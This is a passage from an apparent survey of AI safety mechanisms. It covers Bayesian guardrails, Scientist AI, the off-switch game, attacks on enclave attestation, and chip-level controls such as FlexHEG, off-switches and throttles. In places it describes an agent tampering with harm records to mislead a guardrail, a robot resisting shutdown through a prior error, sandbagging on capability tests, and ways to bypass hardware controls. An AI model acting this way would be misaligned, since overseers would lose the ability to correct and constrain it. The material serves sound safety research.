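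Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, very small values of α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent got little reward. Values near 1 rarely blocked anything and led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. So the cautious rule had no clear advantage at settings that let the agent do much, even though the experiment satisfied the assumption that is hardest to satisfy in the real world.

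The experiment also shows that limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the total risk low. One guardrail used the true theory, yet with a limit of 10% per action it still allowed many explosions. If every action carried a 10% risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

### What the oracle knows about harm

The theorem assumes a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave constructing a process that produces data about harm to future work, and they list translating natural-language safety rules into probabilities as an open problem.

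A particularly awkward case arises when harm occurs but the record shows none. Suppose the true theory counts harm when it happens, while a rival theory counts harm when the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. If the recording fails, the data will show no harm where harm occurred, and the posterior will shift towards the wrong theory. A capable agent could exploit this by tampering with the records.

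Bengio and colleagues point out a partial defence. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay on the list until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. The defence fails if that attempt succeeds, because the tampering would make the data misleading.

Researchers can calculate the posterior exactly for 1,024 simple theories but not for theories of the whole world, which may be too large even to write down. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. The proof doesn't cover the errors these networks would make. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow may find those where the networks underestimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues ask how anyone could ensure that the networks have not learned such loopholes.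 Current verifiers can't rule out these errors in networks as large as these would have to be.

### Scientist AI

Bengio later founded the non-profit LawZero to develop these ideas into a system called Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes the intended system as an AI without goals or memory that gives the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. A guardrail could use it to estimate whether an untrusted agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm. An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), presents Scientist AI as a safer alternative to superintelligent agents.

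The 2024 theorem assumes that the oracle reports its probabilities honestly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that a trained predictor would do so. Ordinary training on text teaches a model to imitate what people write, including their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would instead treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as an observation, and whether the sentence is true as a separate question. Training would push its answers towards the Bayesian posterior. The design also includes consequence-invariant training, which *AI Safety* (2026) calls a distinctive feature of Scientist AI. This is meant to avoid rewarding the predictor for the effects of its predictions, since such rewards could teach it to influence the world.

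If the argument is right, it removes an important danger, because a guardrail with hidden goals could deliberately approve harmful actions. LawZero says that the argument rests on assumptions, is not an absolute guarantee and concerns only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also accepts that people could use the predictor in a system that does pursue goals.

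Public accounts have been less careful. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that the research made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin". Bengio said in an 80,000 Hours interview that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". An honest predictor that has never considered the frost theory will still report a 1% risk. Honesty ensures that the guardrail reports what it concluded from its hypotheses and data, but safety also requires those conclusions to be good enough.

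Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a predictor is unlikely to acquire goals by accident, because predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.) This would be reassuring if training chose among predictors at random, but accurate predictors are also extremely rare among possible networks, and training finds them by searching for them. The argument therefore depends on whether anything in the training favours goals, which is why it matters so much that training does not depend on the consequences of the predictions.

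Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that Bengio has since extended the design and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as reliable in practice and expect it to arrive too late to matter. The agent version needs a separate assessment because acting well requires, beyond good predictions, a choice of goals and a rule for how much risk to accept.

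A good prediction also helps only if the system uses it properly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent that was handling an appeal to restore a video and consulted a different predictor, SafePred, before submitting a dispute. SafePred returned a risk score of zero. The agent took this to confirm that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead. SafePred only advised the agent, whereas the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues studied removes rejected actions from the agent's choices. Even so, a low estimate from such a guardrail would show only a low predicted risk of the kind of harm it measures.

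### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about what people value can also give a machine a reason to let them turn it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action with an unknown value U to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows U and chooses rationally, they will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot, which is never less than the value of acting or of switching itself off.

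For example, suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the person will prevent the bad outcome. By the theorem, a robot with these beliefs has a positive reason to leave its off-switch alone, without anyone programming obedience as a separate rule.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it has no reason to wait for the person's decision, because the decision would give it no useful information. If it also thinks that the person makes a mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so it acts.

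Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that programming errors can put a robot in this position. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a robot tries to learn and serve a person's goals. Suppose the programmers' prior allows an action to be worth 1 or 10, but its true value is −20. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot can't conclude that the action is harmful, because it has no hypothesis in which that is true. It can only interpret the person's move as a mistake, so it carries on. As with the Bayesian oracle, the guarantee fails because the truth was never among the hypotheses, but here the error also disables the switch that people would use to correct it.

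Carey argued that a robot should obey a shutdown command under much weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly, even if the robot's other beliefs about human values are wrong.

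## Secure enclaves and attestation: what a chip can vouch for

People who depend on a small, verified module, such as the one Carey proposed, need to know that the machine is running it and that no other program can alter it. They can't go and check if the machine is in somebody else's data centre, so chip makers offer two features for this situation. A secure enclave is a region of a processor that the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or change. Attestation is a chip's signed statement about which software it is running.

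Engineers also call an enclave a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program. According to *SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, SGX is meant to protect that part from all software on the machine, including the operating system. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud company rents to a customer.

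### How attestation works

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server. It trusts its own analysis program but not the other software on the server. Details differ between products, but the main steps are these:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret that no other chip has. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells components for this purpose, calls it a unique device secret. The chip's signing keys depend on secrets of this kind, and the manufacturer issues certificates for the matching public keys.
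2. When the server loads the program into an enclave, the chip computes a hash of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The chip puts the measurement into a report, together with its firmware version, a random number that the hospital has just sent, and a public key that the program has created inside the enclave. It then signs the report.
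4. The hospital follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and checks the signature. It also checks that the random number is its own, that the firmware is up to date and that the measurement matches its program. If everything is in order, it encrypts the records with the enclave's public key and sends them.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes attestation as a signed statement that the enclave "actually ran the code that the customer wanted to run". The signature alone shows only that someone with access to the signing key signed this measurement after the hospital sent its random number. To conclude that the program is in an enclave on a genuine chip, the hospital must assume that only the chip can use the key, that the chip measures software correctly and that the enclave keeps other software out. Under these assumptions, a valid report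 proves that this software was loaded on a chip holding this key.

An attestation report uses a hash to identify the program a server loaded, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe. The version of FrodoKEM that packed the wrong number of bits into its grid would still produce a valid report. Somebody has to establish separately what the program does. The hash also reflects the program only as it was loaded, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug by sending a malformed record. Similarly, a hash of a language model's weights can show which model a server has loaded, but not whether its answers are harmful.

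A valid report also does not prove that the key is still secret. A signature made with a stolen key is as valid as one made by the chip, so the hospital's check would not reveal the theft.

### Enclaves for AI accelerators

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. An enclave in the main processor offers little protection if it has to send prompts and weights to an unprotected GPU. GPU confidential computing extends the protected region to the GPU, which then signs its own report. According to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA brought the feature to market with its H100 in 2023, and Google announced clusters of confidential H100 machines in May 2025.

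With a secure enclave, a user can keep prompts from a data centre operator they don't trust, and an AI developer can rent the operator's servers without giving it the model's weights. Attestation also lets a user check which model and surrounding software will receive a prompt, if the measurement includes them.

The GPU's protection depends on the main processor. According to researchers quoted in SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's system uses a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor as its trust anchor. If that virtual machine's attestation fails, the GPU's report can't compensate.

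### Three attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclaves in servers:

| Attack | Researchers' universities | What it affected | Memory type | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under $50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX | DDR4 | About $1,000 |
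| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, attestation for NVIDIA GPUs | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

TEE.fail extended the problem to the latest servers, which use DDR5, the newer type of memory. All three attacks required physical access to the server. TEE.fail also required control of the server's operating system, as Schneier on Security notes, but a data-centre operator has both.

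Enclaves relied on the assumption that encryption protects their data in the server's memory chips, which are outside the processor, and that assumption failed. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces much of the problem to deterministic encryption, in which the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who can observe the memory can tell when a value repeats. The paper calls this a step back from the earlier SGX for personal computers, which could protect only 512 megabytes. Server chips can encrypt up to a terabyte, but they also lack the earlier version's protection against someone altering the memory or restoring old contents. According to The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap attack mainly broke confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly broke integrity.

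Most seriously, Chuang and colleagues obtained a signing key from an Intel machine that the attestation system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign reports for software running outside any enclave, and those reports would have passed every check by the hospital in the example. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. Two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, accepted it while the work ran without protection.

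A second assumption was that such an attack would be expensive. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and some services argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out the attack. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same.

### "Outside the threat model"

Researchers told Intel and AMD about the Battering RAM attack in February 2025, SecurityWeek reports. Both replied that physical attacks were outside their threat models. Intel said its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against an attacker with physical access, as it had stated in a 2021 publication. It didn't plan to list the problem as a vulnerability. It recommended an integrity feature on some newer processors as additional protection against such attacks, and said customers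 should understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also announced no fixes in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) or *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

These replies are consistent, because an attack outside a stated threat model doesn't refute the guarantee. But many customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator, who can easily get physical access. Wombatech (2025) blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that use the technology.

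Blockchain services show the mismatch most clearly, because some of them let anyone anywhere join the network with a machine that presents a valid report. One service that Chuang and colleagues examined, BuilderNet, handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have read customers' pending transactions and traded ahead of them without detection. Another service, Secret Network, stored the same master key in every validator's enclave, so breaking into one machine would have exposed the whole network's confidential data.

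Vendors can still fix flaws they exclude from their threat models, when a fix is possible. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access and lies outside the threat model, yet AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025. The encryption in current server chips is harder to change. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated no update to the processor's internal code could change it, so they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

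Some exclusions also cover software attacks. In *SNPeek* and *TDXRay*, AMD discusses tools that a malicious cloud host could use to infer what a protected virtual machine is doing from side effects such as its pattern of memory use. AMD classes these techniques as known and out of scope, and advises developers to write programs whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. A customer told only that the host can't see into the virtual machine wouldn't expect to have to do this.

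Attestation sometimes fails even against attackers it is designed to resist. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw in AMD processors that let a cloud host forge attestation reports by using motherboard firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted.

### When the hardware is wrong

The proofs about seL4 and about Claude's 123 libraries assume that the processor works as its manual describes. Attestation relies on the same assumption, since a faulty chip may measure software wrongly or fail to isolate it.

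The best-known failures are Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in 2018. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions come next and start executing them. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory, and another program can detect them by timing its own operations. The processors gave the right results, so a manual that described only results did not cover the leak. Unmitigated Risk lists two later enclave flaws, both from 2023: Downfall, which affected SGX, and CacheWarp, the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection.

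Processors also contain ordinary mistakes. *VSPECTOR* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check two open-source processors, CVA6 and XiangShan, against the official rules for RISC-V, the design they implement. The program reported 217 possible violations, and the researchers confirmed 148 by hand. These came from 73 distinct bugs, of which 42 were new. Developers have fixed 19 of the new bugs and confirmed another 11.

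One of these bugs affected the separation between virtual machines. When software rearranges a virtual machine's memory, it uses an instruction that makes the processor discard its outdated record of where things are. The processor is supposed to ignore certain bits in this instruction, but XiangShan didn't ignore two of them, and if either was set, it kept the old record. The rules also require software to leave those bits at zero, so programs that follow the rules would not have triggered the bug, but an attacker could break that rule.

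A leading tool for testing processors ran for 24 hours on each design and found none of the 42 new bugs. Such tools run random programs on the processor and on a simulator, and check for differences. One bug was in a feature that two widely used simulators left out, as the rules allow, so comparing the processor with them could not have revealed it.

Jia and colleagues could find these 73 bugs because anyone can read the two designs they studied. Outsiders can't check the designs of most commercial server processors this way. The study doesn't show how many bugs Intel's or AMD's chips have, and perhaps only a few of the 73 are security problems.

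### Flaws in the root of trust

The component that measures everything else is called the root of trust. Caliptra is an open-source design for one, which PUFsecurity says is meant to give every chip in a cloud server a verifiable identity and a trusted way to start up. In December 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw in Caliptra in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*. According to Help Net Security, the flaw was in the firmware update process and could allow the root of trust to run unverified firmware. Such firmware might approve altered software or report a false measurement, and the components that rely on Caliptra would have no independent way to detect it.

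Caliptra had a patch before Anthropic published. Its open design helped because an AI model could review the source code. Other repairs take longer. EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, has a patch for the vulnerability described in Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), but it could take months to reach the machines in use. Attestation can help during such a delay if the report includes the firmware version, because customers can then refuse to send data to a machine that still runs the old version.

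Some flaws can't be completely repaired. To stop attackers from altering a chip's first instructions, manufacturers often put them in memory that nobody can rewrite. This satisfies Anderson's demand for a tamperproof mechanism, but it also prevents the manufacturer from correcting a mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* describes a flaw that the affected phones will have for their lifetime. An attacker needs physical access to the phone, and the flaw doesn't directly compromise Apple's separate Secure Enclave.

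### What proofs about hardware can exclude

Vendors usually respond to a timing leak after somebody finds it, but a proof can rule out the whole category in advance. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives such a proof for a small RISC-V processor that, like commercial ones, guesses which instructions come next.

The proof divides the work between programmers and hardware designers. A program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake takes longer when more of the initial characters are right, so its timing reveals part of the password. Programmers can avoid this by always comparing every character. More generally, they can keep secrets from affecting which instruction runs next, which memory addresses the program uses, and the inputs to instructions whose duration varies. A leakage contract lists these three things, and hardware designers must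 ensure that secrets can affect the processor's timing only through them.

Let p be the public data and s the secret data. Let I(n, p, s) be the listed events in the first n instructions, and C(m, p, s) what an observer sees in the first m clock cycles. In its simplest form, the property is, for every p:

if I(n, p, s) is the same for every s, whatever n is,
then C(m, p, s) is the same for every s, whatever m is

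If a program keeps its secrets out of the listed events, the processor's timing can't reveal those secrets. The result covers leaks nobody has discovered yet, because it limits what an observer can see and doesn't depend on a list of known attacks.

The timing of a processor's response to an interrupt could leak a secret, as could the order in which seL4 runs programs. Lau and colleagues let designers choose the response timing, but it may depend only on public information.

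They also connected the hardware proof to software. For a program that encrypts data with the Salsa20 cipher, a single theorem covers both the program and the processor, so the contract between them no longer belongs in the trusted computing base. Mistakes are common in such contracts. For example, the verified cryptographic library HACL\* assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, but on some processors it doesn't.

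The model is much simpler than a server chip. Its processor has a small instruction set, runs one thread and can't modify its own program. The proof excludes power consumption, timing within a clock cycle and all physical attacks, so even extending it to a full Intel processor wouldn't have prevented TEE.fail. The proof also covers only the design, and the factory still has to produce a chip that matches it.

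Researchers have proved security properties of larger instruction sets, but the proofs don't cover the circuits. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* describes a proof about Morello, an experimental Arm architecture. Ordinary programs refer to memory by an address, which a bug or an attacker can change to any other address. CHERI, the technology behind Morello, replaces addresses with capabilities, which contain both an address and the limits of the memory a program may use. A program can narrow these limits but not widen them. According to the theorem, the set of capabilities available to any code never grows during normal execution.

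A mistake in the architecture would appear in every chip that follows it, so it makes sense to complete the proof before anyone manufactures one. But the theorem describes what the instructions are supposed to do, and a chip may implement them wrongly, as XiangShan did with its memory instruction. The Morello team generated tests to look for such differences and found several bugs, none of which affected the security of capabilities.

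### Who has to be trusted

Anyone who relies on an attestation report must first trust the manufacturer to design the chip correctly and to certify only keys that belong to genuine chips. If the manufacturer certified a key stored in an ordinary file, whether by mistake, under legal pressure or after a theft, outsiders couldn't tell from the report.

They also have to trust whoever can use an accepted signing key. Only the chip should be able to use its key, but an attacker needs to extract just one. Suppose a service accepts reports from any of 100,000 chips, and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance that its key has been extracted. The probability that at least one key has been extracted is 63%. A service can reduce this risk by accepting only specific chips in places it knows to be secure. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing lists of accepted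 chips or checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre.

Both measures make the data-centre operator part of the trusted computing base again, because the operator must keep attackers away from the hardware and must not attack it. The hospital may accept this, since the enclave can still protect its records from network intruders, other customers and administrators who can log in to the server but can't open it, except through the side channels that vendors exclude. The arrangement is much weaker when the machine's owner is the suspected adversary, as with chips meant to limit which AI workloads their owners can run, because the owner has the time and physical access that an attack requires.

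## Chips designed to limit AI: guarantee processors, off-switches and throttles

A secure enclave protects a customer's program from the owner of the machine. Some researchers want to build chips that also limit how the owner, or an AI model running on the chip, can use the chip. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, so a large developer would find it hard to avoid a rule built into new chips. Three recent designs are a monitor around the chip, an off-switch spread throughout it, and a throttle that slows it down.

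### A monitor around the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a system called FlexHEG. It adds a guarantee processor to each AI chip and puts both in a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything outside it, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out, and some of the chip's internal state. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

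Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend an interlock for the most robust guarantees. An interlock places the guarantee processor directly on the chip's data path, so it can check traffic without anyone having to trust the chip's internal workings. One way to build it is to replace the network interface controller, which connects the chip to others in the data centre. Another company might be able to do this without the chip maker's help.

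The result resembles Anderson's reference monitor. The enclosure is meant to make it tamperproof, and the interlock to ensure that the system always invokes it. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it. Anderson also wanted the mechanism to be small enough to analyse completely. That becomes harder as the rules get more complicated, because the guarantee processor has to run general-purpose programs that its controllers can replace.

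Some rules would be simple, such as a limit on how many chips can work together or a requirement that a chip stay near a trusted landmark. A limit on training needs more coordination. Suppose a treaty allows at most 10²⁵ operations to train any one model. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and sends a signed count to the others. Together they can certify that the total is below the limit without revealing the total. If 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they would reach the limit after 29 days, and the guarantee processors could halt the training.

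FlexHEG could also encrypt a trained model so that only approved devices can run it, or stop training if the model scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. The second safeguard is weaker, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult open problem".

The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree on them. The devices could also be designed to stop working unless they are updated about every three months. Those updates would keep the rules current. But whoever approves them could change what the device guarantees, and perhaps who approves later updates, so an audit of today's rules doesn't establish what the device will enforce next year.

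### An off-switch in thousands of parts

FlexHEG concentrates enforcement in one processor, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies as a single point of failure. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as sending data one way or another, and stops doing it without regular permission:

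1. When the chip starts, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends this number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit and increases the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

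The random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence. The public key isn't secret, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting it, whereas the attackers in the last section could forge reports once they had a chip's signing key.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100.

Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Its engineers would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders, who have to succeed every time while an attacker has to succeed only once. The argument works for attacks on individual blocks, but not for a weakness that they all share. A thief with the authoriser's private key could issue valid licences for every block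 that accepts that key. Petrie therefore proposes requiring several parties to sign each licence, giving different batches of chips different keys, and mixing several kinds of block.

The chip also needs complete mediation internally, meaning that every useful computation must pass through at least one security block. Otherwise, an attacker can rewrite a program to use only the unprotected route. Petrie suggests auditing the physical layout to rule out such a route.

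In the basic design, the blocks measure only how much the chip is used. Licences for particular models or workloads are a possible extension. An authoriser who wants to stop a dangerous project has to learn about it some other way and then refuse the next licence. If licences last several days, the project can continue until they run out. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but leave less time to restore a broken connection before legitimate users lost the use of their chips.

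### Slowing a model down

The third design can slow a chip by degrees instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026), from a Princeton team, proposes doing this by restricting the chip's access to its own memory. The team describes the method as "non-bypassable AI capability control".

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, reusing a lot of data (prefill), then produces the reply one token at a time, often waiting for data from memory (decode). The throttles act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, and on the smaller "shared memory" inside each processing core. The table shows the loss of speed when each resource falls to one eighth of normal or, for latency, when the delay rises eightfold.

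| What the throttle restricts | How it works | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added one-bit storage circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | New data can enter only part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 latency | Each request waits longer | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 bandwidth | The cache sends responses less often | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | Fewer memory banks can respond at once | 63% | 17% | None |

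The added circuits are a negligible part of a modern GPU. But no single throttle severely slows both phases, so limiting a model in both requires at least two throttles.

The prefill throttles take effect quickly. Speed settles after about 5,000 clock cycles for shared-memory access, 5,000 to 7,000 for L2 bandwidth and 80,000 for L2 size. The L2 size throttle takes longest because old data stays in the closed part of the cache until new data replaces it. Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the stated clock speed of 1,410 MHz it is about 57 microseconds, which is nearly a thousand times shorter.

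All these results come from a simulation of NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU. The researchers used a real A100 only to check which computations were representative. They expect similar results on newer chips, which have the same kinds of memory, but they didn't simulate any.

They also tested six programs that don't use language models, including scientific and graphics software. These generally slowed down much less, although one was an exception because it relied heavily on the shared memory that the throttle restricts. This selectivity is useful on a chip that several programs share. But the throttle distinguishes programs only by how they use memory. A language model helping to design a vaccine performs the same kinds of operations as one helping to design a biological weapon, so the throttle would slow both equally.

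### Who pulls the trigger?

The adversary in Ma and Forzani's threat model can be an AI agent with broad control of the computer's software, a person with physical access to the chip, or both. Ma and Forzani assume that neither can alter the hardware on the chip and that no software interface to the throttle exists. "Non-bypassable" follows almost immediately, since these assumptions exclude both ways of disabling the throttle. The hardware assumption is more plausible than the assumptions that failed in the enclave attacks, because changing circuits inside a chip is much harder than reading signals outside it. Even if nobody can disable the throttle, it still has to be switched on at the right time.

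Ma and Forzani leave the detection of dangerous behaviour to other researchers. They suggest that a circuit on the chip might one day recognise it, which would require progress in understanding what happens inside AI models, or that a trusted authority could send a signed command. The signature prevents an attacker from forging the command, but not from blocking it. If the chip runs at full speed until a command arrives, an attacker can keep it running that way by cutting the network cable.

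Petrie's off-switch avoids this problem because the chip eventually stops if it receives no new permission. A throttle could likewise slow the chip whenever permission runs out, but a network failure would then slow legitimate work too.

If a detector recognises 90% of dangerous sessions, the other 10% still run at full speed. In the sessions it catches, cutting the speed by 80% reduces a model's output from 50 tokens per second to 10. A 1,000-token recipe for a poison then takes 100 seconds instead of 20, and it is just as dangerous. The delay matters more when an AI agent is breaking into a computer network, because defenders have five times as long to respond. But if the work can be divided among machines, an attacker with five throttled chips can recover the speed of one normal chip.

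Ma and Forzani reply that slowing a model gives investigators time, or forces an attacker to use a smaller and less capable model. A throttle also makes false alarms less disruptive, so the detector could be more sensitive. An operator who would never shut down a data centre on a vague suspicion might agree to slow part of it for an hour.

### Operation counts and purposes

The throttle doesn't examine the chip's work at all, the security blocks count operations, and FlexHEG can read the data itself. Recent experiments show how much an inspector can learn from measurements less intrusive than FlexHEG's.

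In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest workloads, which were disguised and of a kind absent from its training data. These results hold against a chip's owner only if the owner can't falsify the readings, which would require additional hardware protection.

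In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own sensor around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. After they improved the detector, it recognised at least 98% of training runs disguised in each of four ways. They tested only one GPU, and a regulator using the method would need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

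*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that inspectors in a data centre would find "no physical traces" separating permitted from prohibited computation. That is too pessimistic if the rule prohibits all training, because training produces a recognisable pattern of power use. But the claim is right if the rule only prohibits training for a particular purpose, since the same number of operations, moving the same amount of data, can produce a model that finds software flaws for their owners to repair or for criminals to exploit.

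Harmful work can also require very little computation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Such a change uses far less computation than the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities". A limit on computation strict enough to catch it would also stop almost all ordinary use of AI.

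FlexHEG could look for harmful material in the data, but it would need a rule for recognising harm, and there is no agreed formula for one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that even a correct rule against certain capabilities could leave a danger. A model with none of the prohibited capabilities might still speed up research in general, and a country could use the results against its rivals.

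### Chips outside the mechanism

A mechanism that controls every operation on one chip does not stop other chips from doing the same work. Complete mediation would prevent a particular use of AI entirely only if it covered every machine in the world capable of that use.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all leading chip designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones useless for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster, but attackers might find it easier to detach.

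Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip carried the mechanism from today, existing chips would provide only about 8% of the total after three years. But until they wore out, they could still do everything they can do now. The mechanism would therefore be better at enforcing a rule about who may train the largest model than at preventing a harm that today's chips are already powerful enough to cause. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could govern only the frontier of AI.

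These mechanisms would also not cover chips from a manufacturer outside the agreement, or many personal computers. Gomes notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. A smuggled chip, by contrast, would still contain its built-in mechanism. Petrie's off-switch could be particularly useful against smuggling, since the new owner would need licences from an authoriser who could refuse them.

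### What exists at the end of 2026

All three designs are still proposals, although Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites an estimate that about 18 months of concerted research could produce convincing FlexHEG prototypes. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a warning that the technology might need "several years". Both estimates may be right, because a prototype would still have to withstand attacks and go into mass production.

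Companies and governments have made more progress on checking where chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that researchers have demonstrated on H100s. A trusted server at a known location sends a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Like attestation, the method assumes the signing key is still inside the chip.

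NVIDIA's own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers sends readings about the GPUs to a cloud service and helps to verify their firmware (NVIDIA, 2026). In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs reports that the service can't disable a chip and doubts that it would do much against smuggling, because customers could decline to use it.

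In November, NVIDIA made the service mandatory for new cloud partners in South-East Asia, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). On 30 November, the company extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will inspect customers' sites.

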